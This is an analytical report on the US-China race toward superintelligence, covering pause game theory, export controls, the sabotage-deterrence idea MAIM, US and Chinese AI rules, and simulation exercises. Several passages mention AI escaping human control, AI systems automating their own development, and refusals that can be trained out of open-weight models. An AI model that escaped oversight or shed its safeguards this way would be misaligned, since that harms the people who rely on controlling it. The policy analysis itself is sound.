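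Each country has two thresholds for how bad losing control must be, relative to how good victory is, before it will pause. Above the lower one, it will pause if its rival does, and above the upper one, it will pause even if its rival races. With equal rivals, a winner-take-all prize and little technological uncertainty (0.1 on the model's scale), the paper's formulas put the lower threshold at about 1.6 and the upper one at about 8.9. A mutual pause is therefore stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, but until that ratio reaches about 8.9, each country must also trust the other to pause.

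In the worked example above, a catastrophe is four times as bad as victory is good, so C would be 4, and both models are stag hunts. At a risk of 15 per cent, a country in the worked example must be 55 per cent confident that its rival will also pause, compared with about 31 per cent in this model. The threshold is lower here mainly because a country that pauses alone still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, so misplaced trust does it less harm.

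Two conditions make a pause easier. If victory brings a smaller advantage (0.7 instead of 1), the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If technological uncertainty doubles, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither country can count on winning by sprinting. The paper argues that the cost leaders perceive matters most in practice, and that it is rising. It cites the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which more than 30,000 people signed; a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe; and the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries endorsed at Britain's Bletchley Park summit.

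Most of this evidence comes from the United States and its allies, and public support for a ban is weak evidence of what Xi or Trump would give up to avoid a loss of control. Arguing against a moratorium, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment shortly after a public call for a prohibition in October 2025. It concluded that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

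In the model, a pause is also just a slower, safer race that one country still wins. If a moratorium stopped both countries, neither would win the prize. A country that expected to lose even a careful race might prefer that to the model's pause, so the formulas may overstate how hard it is to persuade a country that is behind.

### The argument from the racers' own premises

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, arrive at a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma, by a different route. Their target is the proposal for a US government project to reach advanced AI first, modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. A congressional commission on China recommended such a programme in 2024. Katzke and Futerman grant its supporters two premises. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments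 understand this and put their own survival first. They then argue that anyone who accepts both premises should expect a race to be disastrous, for these reasons:

- War becomes more likely. An advantage is decisive only if it defeats nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the work was complete, in the hope of keeping the war limited.
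- Losing control becomes more likely. A state can pull away from everyone else only if its AI improves extremely fast, and that is when controlling it would be hardest.
- Power at home becomes concentrated. Whoever controlled the system could overpower the rest of the country, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman consider three cases in which a superintelligence project could avoid the danger of war, and find none of them promising. If the rival has not noticed what superintelligence means, there is no race to win. If the project is secret, it will probably not stay secret, since it needs huge amounts of electricity, hardware and staff. If the rival does not attack because it expects to win, it must be close behind, which leaves the leader no time to work on safety. Espionage creates a further dilemma, because a rival that can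 steal the results will keep up, while one that cannot has more reason to attack.

In their example, joint restraint has a value of 10, racing alone 2, joint racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This is why they believe that checks on compliance could be good enough even if they are far from perfect.

The paper also describes a less hopeful case, in which the United States is 90 per cent sure that it could control superintelligence and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America does not. If a Chinese victory is as bad as a loss of control, a state concerned only with its survival goes ahead, because the 10 per cent risk of losing control is smaller than the 20 per cent risk of a Chinese victory. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent confident that China would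 do the same.

The two sets of numbers are so far apart because the second includes only one of the dangers, the loss of control. Including a serious risk of war makes the case for holding back much stronger. Much therefore depends on whether leaders believe that racing could lead to an attack on their data centres, and so far they have had little reason to believe it.

The argument is also narrow. It applies only to those who accept both premises, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most American policymakers in 2024 wanted a general technological lead and were not planning to rush to superintelligence. A government could accept the whole argument and still compete for customers and for most military uses of AI.

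### A secure lead

If trust is scarce, the leading country might try to do without it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that restricting China's supply of chips gives democracies time to make powerful AI safe. The reasoning follows from Armstrong and colleagues' D/e formula, in which the leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. A government that is a year ahead could spend several months testing a dangerous system and still finish first, without needing a treaty, inspectors or trust in Beijing.

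Amodei also thinks that a lead could grow, because AI systems can help to build better ones. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes him as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". If he is right, export controls that preserve even a few months' lead are worth large sacrifices.

Export controls leave American companies free to race one another, so the controls achieve what Amodei wants only when combined with something that restrains the leader, such as domestic rules or an agreement among the companies.

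The formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also show how a lead changes the prospects for an agreement. With the prize and the uncertainty as in the first case above, the cost of losing control (C) has to reach these levels:

| Leader's capability advantage | Mutual pause is stable from | Trust becomes unnecessary from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

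A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. With an advantage of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does once C reaches about 1.4. The laggard will not pause while C is below 3.6, because it would probably lose a careful race and has little to protect. Once losing control looks bad enough that the laggard will pause too, the two can do so without trusting each other.

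When C is 2, equal rivals that trust each other can both pause, and the risk of catastrophe in the model is zero. If they don't trust each other, both race and the risk is 15 per cent. If one has a lead of 0.2, it pauses while the other races, and the risk is about 6 per cent. A secure lead is therefore better than an open race but worse than an agreement, so how much export controls help depends on whether the rivals could have reached an agreement without them.

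Critics of the controls reply that they make an agreement harder to reach. As China's chip industry grows, Washington will have less to withhold or to offer. And after four years of American efforts to keep China behind, Beijing may well see an American proposal for a joint pause as a way of making the gap permanent. In the worked example, a risk of 10 per cent requires 82 per cent confidence, and it is hard to imagine China having that much confidence in a country that is restricting its computing power.

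Some supporters of a lead have described its purpose in terms that make this worse. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. They argue that such language gives China and Russia clear grounds to fear for their security. Beijing sees preparation for lasting dominance in a lead that Americans regard as a margin for safety.

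The controls could still help secure an agreement if Washington were willing to trade access to chips for verified limits. Access would make joint restraint worth more to China and so reduce the confidence it needs to hold back, just as raising the value of restraint from 6 to 8 cut the confidence needed from 82 to 60 per cent. But the chips would also shorten the American lead, which protects Washington if the agreement fails.

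### Chinese fears for the nuclear deterrent

Chinese military researchers already see American AI as a threat to their country's nuclear missiles. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, summarises a New York Times investigation of 23 November. The newspaper's chief China correspondent, Chris Buckley, reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies for it. China's deterrent depends on enough missiles surviving a first strike to hit back, and the researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike those missiles faster. Two of them, from the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that the United States could cut the time it needs for nuclear decisions from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

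The size of the forces helps explain the fear. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts the Chinese arsenal at about 600 warheads in July, and the Times gave a figure of 620. The United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed, with more in storage. A smaller force can spare fewer weapons if an enemy learns where to find them. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, told the Times that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry, which links the export controls directly to nuclear security.

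China has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July 2026 it test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine. It is also testing AI that would help its missiles evade defences. Forecasters widely expect its arsenal to reach about 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Many in Washington see this build-up as a rush towards parity with the United States. But Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, concludes from Chinese sources that since the 1960s China's leaders have shaped the force according to who they judged to be their main adversary. On that reading, China is responding to American capabilities, and reassurance about them might slow the build-up. Reassurance would achieve little if Beijing wants parity for its own sake.

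AI cannot be the original cause in either case. China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, and that growth began well before today's AI systems existed. Studies by military researchers do not state government policy, and people who work on a country's defences have some incentive to describe threats as large. Still, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the Times that the risks weigh heavily in Beijing, and more than 100 studies are at least good evidence that the concern is widespread among specialists.

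It is uncertain whether the fear is technically justified. Countermeasures might defeat such methods, and Rendall and colleagues add that AI could in some respects make nuclear weapons easier to protect. They also point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a state quick to fire in a crisis. If Chinese commanders believed they had 90 seconds, they might prepare to launch on warning or hand part of the decision to a machine, whatever American AI could actually do.

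A moratorium on superintelligence would leave most of this fear in place, because the fear concerns systems that find and track targets, which both armed forces can improve without anything resembling superintelligence. The moratorium might even make Beijing suspicious if the United States stopped work on a distant danger but carried on with the one that Chinese officers worry about.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

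A state that fears its rival's AI this much might decide to stop it by force. In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed basing a system of deterrence on that possibility. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear age.

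In this account, the United States and China each threaten to sabotage any project by the other that could upset the balance of power. Russia and other capable states could also make or face such threats. The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. A state that started one might reach superintelligence while its rivals were still months behind, or it might lose control of the result. Either outcome would threaten other states, so they would act before the project was complete.

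A state would sabotage a rival's project in steps, starting with espionage and covert interference in training runs. If the project continued, the state would move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step gives the other side a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such attacks are practical because the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

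A MAIM attack is preemptive, whereas MAD relies on retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran developing nuclear weapons. They present it as a way to hold back dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something better. Meanwhile, states would discuss where the limits are, avoid fortifying their data centres in ways that look like preparation for a sudden push ahead, and accept some inspection.

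In the worked example, the threat of sabotage could make restraint the better choice even when the danger of racing is too low to do so. At p = 0.05, racing against a restrained rival is worth 7.5, against 6 for restraint. If sabotage left the racer with nothing, restraint would be better once the chance of success exceeded 20 per cent. If sabotage only halved the project's value, that chance would have to exceed 40 per cent. The choice therefore depends on how much damage saboteurs can do and whether they would know when to strike.

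### Thresholds and hidden projects

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD works partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line, and that AI has no equivalent. David Abecassis develops the objection in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. If the trigger is a fleet of AI systems already doing research, he argues, rivals would be reacting at the last possible moment. A state could also approach that point gradually, with its AI systems doing a little more of the research each month, so that no single step justified an attack.

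Moving the line earlier creates other difficulties. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can improve a model considerably after its main training. A general improvement in programming also makes a model better at AI research, so a limit on one is nearly a limit on both.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursion is a usable red line, since most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They add that deterrence has never needed exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no country has taken down the American power grid.

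The comparison is only partly convincing, because a blackout is sudden and the whole country would notice it, while AI research is becoming automated gradually inside private companies. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of AI improving AI were arguably already visible, given how much of the engineering AI coding agents now do. If so, both countries may be crossing the line without having agreed that it exists.

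A threat also fails if the state making it cannot see the rival's project. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, argues that a state that cannot track its rival's progress may attack a harmless project, or miss a dangerous one until it suddenly advances. Satellites can find a very large data centre but cannot show what its machines are computing.

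Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they answer that any race for superintelligence has this problem, with or without MAIM, and that their proposals for inspection and dialogue would reduce it. MIRI argues that this reasoning is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspection, yet without inspection nobody knows when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else its rival values, which would be ordinary coercion between nuclear powers.

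### Delay and escalation

Even a well-timed attack might do too little. Developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. The hardware of an AI project may be spread over many sites and several owners. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both projects, but none of the games Abecassis had seen ended with a halt to development. The games are a small sample, and their players were not heads of government.

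If sabotage only delays a project, a state that expects superintelligence to bring it world dominance will probably accept the delay. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, go further and argue that a state may as well defy the threat of sabotage, since at worst it loses the programme it would have given up by complying.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a state that is determined to continue. If rivals reserved their worst attacks for the most dangerous methods, they would push the state towards safer ones. Defending its data centres would take money and time. A state that fortified its project and refused all talks would also reveal its intentions, and others could then consider stronger measures. This is a more modest claim than nuclear deterrence, since the threat serves to slow and steer the race, with force in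 reserve.

Critics worry most about the force held in reserve. If damage to AI projects is not enough to deter a rival, the threat has to include other targets, and the further a state escalates, the closer it comes to war. Rehman and colleagues call sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the bid for dominance is the aggression and that stopping it is self-defence. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes.

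It is unclear whether a government would go that far. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless, particularly while many leaders regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. An intelligence explosion that was plainly under way could lead a government to take a similar risk, as could a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. MAIM would then be weakest at the start, when few leaders believe in the danger, and most likely to cause war near the end, when more of them do.

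Sabotage also works as a warning only if the victim knows who carried it out. Hendrycks and Khoja describe early attacks as a message that a rival has crossed a line, but they also maintain that MAIM does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, since the risk of sabotage deters either way. If a training run fails and nobody can tell whether the cause was China, a domestic competitor or a software fault, the American government learns nothing about what Beijing will tolerate, and it may retaliate against the wrong country.

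The Chinese studies lend some support to MAIM's premise that a nuclear power will see a rival's AI as a threat to its own survival, but less to its remedy. The systems those researchers fear belong to military surveillance and targeting programmes, which would survive the loss of a training run at a commercial laboratory. China's visible response has been to protect its missiles and develop military AI. Neither measure requires a red line or knowledge of what is happening inside an American data centre.

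Abecassis suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the gathering of large amounts of compute in one place. Outsiders can see a chip factory or a giant data centre long before it produces anything dangerous, so a state would have time to object, negotiate or apply pressure short of an attack. But such an early limit would make everyone wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI. It would also constrain ordinary commerce, where neither government has so far shown much wish to hold back.

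## What the rivalry has done to safety rules in Washington and Beijing

If the models are right, competition erodes precautions that take a lot of time but leaves those that take little. Rule-making in the two countries is only a rough test of this, because politicians and companies have their own reasons to dislike rules and can use a foreign rival as an excuse. Rivalry blocks a rule if officials would have adopted it without the competition. If something else, such as a company's profits or a leader's dislike of regulation, would have been enough to block it, rivalry is only the stated reason. To tell these cases apart, it helps to check whether the decision changed while China's position stayed the same, and whether the companies that would have paid to comply wanted the rule.

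### The order that Trump postponed

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American officials with its ability to break into computer systems. The White House drafted an executive order under which companies could submit their most advanced models to national security agencies up to 90 days before release. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the scheme was voluntary and that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support. The White House called off the signing on 21 May, about three hours before the ceremony.

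Trump gave the rivalry as his reason for postponing the order. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). But some of Nextgov's sources said that several chief executives could not attend the signing (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, also phoned the president that morning, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who both run companies that develop advanced models, made similar calls. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary testing would turn into licensing, perhaps under a later president, and slow American companies down. One source told reporters that Trump "just hates regulation" (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance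 by Phone Call*).

The worry about China was partly justified. Ninety days is about as long as the shortest estimate of the American lead, and a queue for testing could have made the wait longer. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite the policy analyst Neil Chilson, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. But the review would have delayed only a model's release. Researchers could have kept training the next one, so the review would have had little effect on the lead inside the laboratories, which matters most in a contest for superintelligence. The delay also would not have grown from one model to the next, because each would have come out 90 days late. Chinese companies that learn from American models by distillation would also have had to wait.

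Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after the postponement. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* describes how his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, revived it with Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. They cut the review from 90 days to 30 and changed little else of substance. Executives at several large AI companies had told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, and Trump approved the text once he felt enough of the industry accepted the 30-day review.

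The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the National Security Agency decide which models have enough hacking ability to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Another clause rules out using this part of the order to create mandatory licensing. The May draft already had that clause, so the signed order is weaker than the draft mainly because its review is shorter. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, called the voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

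China fell no further behind between 21 May and 2 June, but the burden on American companies changed, as did their willingness to accept it. Rivalry may have helped to shorten the review, but it did not block the order, and the companies' objections explain the timing better. Signing the order also allowed Bessent to explore talks with China on a similar framework, which had been on hold until the administration settled its policy at home.

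### A halt without a licensing law

Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the legal publication Lawfare described the result as licensing in practice.

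One of the leading American laboratories could not offer its best models for 19 days, which is more disruptive than a planned 30-day review that a company can build into its schedule. The fear of losing ground to China did not prevent this. Rivalry may even have encouraged it, since a government can hold back a dangerous model to keep it from a rival. That motive protects against theft and misuse abroad, but it gives a government no reason to slow down research that stays inside an American laboratory.

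Frazier and Rozenshtein had foreseen something like this in May, when they argued that scrapping the order would leave the government to act case by case. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called that arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". The administration drafted an order for a more settled system, with a self-regulatory body for the companies that build frontier models, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. At the same time, the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models, which Nvidia and other technology companies opposed (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*).

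### China as an argument against state laws

The administration has invoked the rivalry most persistently against state AI laws. In a December executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump declared that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws.

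In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to make the policy law. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would bar states from regulating AI development, on the ground that such development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. It would not create a new federal body to regulate AI. The text refers to "global AI dominance" without naming China, but supporters of the policy did name it. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's unified approach is the right AI regulatory path* backed the framework because the country was preparing for "an AI arms race against China". The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* warned that a stricter bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, would give China the lead. The Senate Commerce Committee had used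 the same argument against state rules.

Several of the administration's reasons are unrelated to China. In the December order, it objects that 50 sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination could make models give false answers, and that some states regulate business beyond their borders. A company that wanted one lenient national rule would want it just as much if China had no AI industry.

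The AI industry also pays for political campaigns that invoke the rivalry with China. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025). By April 2026, the network and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave all of the $25 million that the main committee raised in the first quarter, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

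One of the network's advertisements, for a congressional candidate in Texas, promised American technology investment to beat China without mentioning AI, CNN found. A related non-profit, Build American AI, reportedly paid social media influencers to promote American AI and present China's progress as a threat (IBTimes UK, *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*). Some technology investors have gone further and claimed that China pays local opponents of data centres. That theory has spread despite a lack of evidence, according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. The donors may well believe what they say about China, but their financial interest in light regulation would be enough to explain the spending even if they didn't.

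Some of the industry's money is on the other side, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency. It is also not clear that the China argument has persuaded the wider public. In a poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 79 per cent wanted the government to test models before release, and 87 per cent wanted it to be able to block those that threatened national security. A campaign group's poll calls for some caution, but in May more than 60 prominent Trump supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, also asked him to require testing.

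The attack on state laws has so far failed to stop the most important ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Three large states then went ahead, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) set out:

| State law | In force from | Main duties of large frontier developers |
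|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Illinois adopted its law in July 2026, after both the December order and the March framework. But none of the three laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. Publishing its own framework takes a company some staff time, and it reports incidents only after they happen, so it can comply without falling behind. The models predict that precautions of this kind will survive a race. However, rules that are easy to comply with are easier to pass in any industry, so the survival of these laws is only weak evidence for the theory.

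Proposals that would cause longer delays have not advanced as far. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Neither proposal had become law by early December.

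### Companies that ask for a common brake

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause. They reasoned that no company or country can slow down alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains.

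*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), shows 1,134 signatories that day, 267 of them anonymous. The total later reached 1,386. Fortune (2026) named Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, among the signatories. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, in a comment that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic had separately asked all laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin to build their own successors, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

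The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to the best-known of these games, but the signatories describe something closer to a stag hunt, since they say they would accept a slower pace if others did. Signing the statement required little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that they would slow down. Anthropic released two more frontier models in the four months that followed, which is consistent both with the claim that nobody can stop alone and with a company having no intention of stopping.

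Amodei has changed position more than once. Technology analyst Paul Triolo's 2025 Cairo Review essay, *A Costly Illusion of Control*, quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo writes that by 2025 Amodei firmly supported winning that race. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed.

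On 3 September the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois AI safety laws similarly urged the laboratories to negotiate a framework for pacing AI development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Such a deal would directly address the race among American companies, but any Chinese developer outside it would gain ground while it lasted.

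Trump turned the idea down the day after Amodei spoke. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" but feared losing the country's edge, according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) judged significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident.

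This is the best evidence that rivalry blocked restraint in Washington. In May, the companies that objected to testing would have had to pay for it, and that was enough to explain the result. In September, the heads of the leading laboratories were themselves asking for a slowdown, so commercial interests are a much weaker explanation. But Trump also said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", so his refusal may reflect a low estimate of the danger as much as a fear of China. As in the earlier worked example, a leader who thinks the danger is small enough should race however much he trusts his rival. A shock could change Trump's estimate of the danger without changing his fear of China.

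### Rules in China

For several years, China has regulated AI services more tightly than the United States has. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. The service's output must uphold "core socialist values". By the end of 2024, the internet regulator had registered 302 services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

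China's rules weaken the argument that reviewing AI models before release would make the United States lose its lead. China already requires such a review, and its companies have stayed within months of the frontier. The comparison has limits, because Chinese officials mainly look for politically unwelcome content rather than test whether a model can break into a power grid. The Communist Party also has a strong interest in controlling what people read, so its willingness to burden companies for that purpose does not show that it would do so to prevent an accident.

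Competition has probably softened the Chinese rules as well. A draft of April 2023 would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version, published in July, required them only to take effective steps to improve it, and exempted research and products not offered to the public in China. Chinese companies were then trying to catch up with ChatGPT, but the government also wanted to revive the country's technology sector after a long regulatory crackdown, so foreign rivalry was at most one of the causes. The exemption matters for the most serious risks because a laboratory can train a dangerous model and use it internally without being covered by the rules.

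That may change. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (*China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*, 2026). Such standards could cover training, which the 2023 measures do not. The announcement does not settle how strict they will be or whether they will apply to laboratories the state considers strategically important.

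In the same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Qiushi carries ideas that the party wants its officials to take seriously, so its editors clearly consider the subject acceptable. But the essay also has a diplomatic use. Most frontier models are American, so a warning about them supports Beijing's claim to a larger role in writing global AI rules.

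A Chinese company has given up some capability for safety. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Removing the material makes more sense for an open-weight model than training it to refuse, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

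Moonshot gave up little. K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33 per cent, and it became the strongest open-weight model in the world anyway. Most customers do not pay for hacking skill. Rivalry may also have encouraged the change, since Washington had been considering a ban on Chinese open models and Moonshot had reason to look responsible abroad. A company can take this kind of precaution without falling behind in a race, so it is weak evidence that Moonshot would delay a model for six months while a competitor caught up.

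### What China is racing for

Americans who oppose a slowdown assume that China would use the time to reach superintelligence first. Jacob Helberg, then a member of the congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, told Reuters in November 2024 that China was racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sacks sees the contest with China as potentially existential, according to Kahn. The best evidence for this view comes from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI, and Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence.

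Triolo disagrees, arguing that the leading Chinese developers are civilian companies with few or no military links, and that all of them concentrate on civilian uses. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) judged that Beijing had not yet fully mobilised its industry for AI and did not yet see the technology as a threat to Communist Party rule. Rendall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026. Chinese policy documents support them. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A government preparing for one decisive breakthrough would have less reason to measure progress by adoption.

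Triolo's point about civilian companies proves less than it seems to, since OpenAI and Anthropic are also civilian companies and both are trying to build extremely powerful AI. Beijing's limits on purchases of American H200 chips, imposed to protect its own chipmakers, are better evidence. A state that expected the first superintelligence to arrive within a year or two and decide the balance of power would buy every H200 it could get. The limits make sense if China isn't racing, or if it expects a long race in which a secure chip supply in 2030 matters more than extra computing power in 2026.

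The two sides are partly describing different people. Some Chinese founders want to build AGI, while the state spends most of its effort on adoption and self-sufficiency. If so, an American slowdown would still let Chinese laboratories catch up with published models, but it would not obviously give superintelligence to the Chinese government, which is not racing to build it. The danger is that China might start racing because Americans believe it already is. Brundage and Werner warn that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to its survival, it might cut corners on safety and concentrate its resources in one national champion. It could then build a data centre of 5 or 10 gigawatts much faster than the United States, because it can expand its power supply more quickly.

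### Races in simulation

In simulation exercises, people play the part of these governments before the real decisions have to be made. The best-documented is Intelligence Rising, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Participants play leaders in the American and Chinese governments and in AI companies. Each turn, they choose what to research and which policies to pursue, and facilitators decide the results. The paper draws on 43 games over four years.

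Racing repeatedly destabilised the games, and international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Corporate and national interests conflicted, much as they did in Washington over the testing order, and players with weak cybersecurity could lose their lead.

These patterns are the facilitators' observations, and the game's design limits what they can show. There was no comparison group without a race, and the people who drew the conclusions had also built the game and judged its outcomes. Players know the exercise is about the dangers of AI, which may make them quicker to negotiate than a president who doubts the danger exists. Later exercises have the same weakness. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran about 25 of them while preparing *AI 2027* (2025), its scenario of a race to superintelligence,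 so the scenario and the games are not independent evidence for each other.

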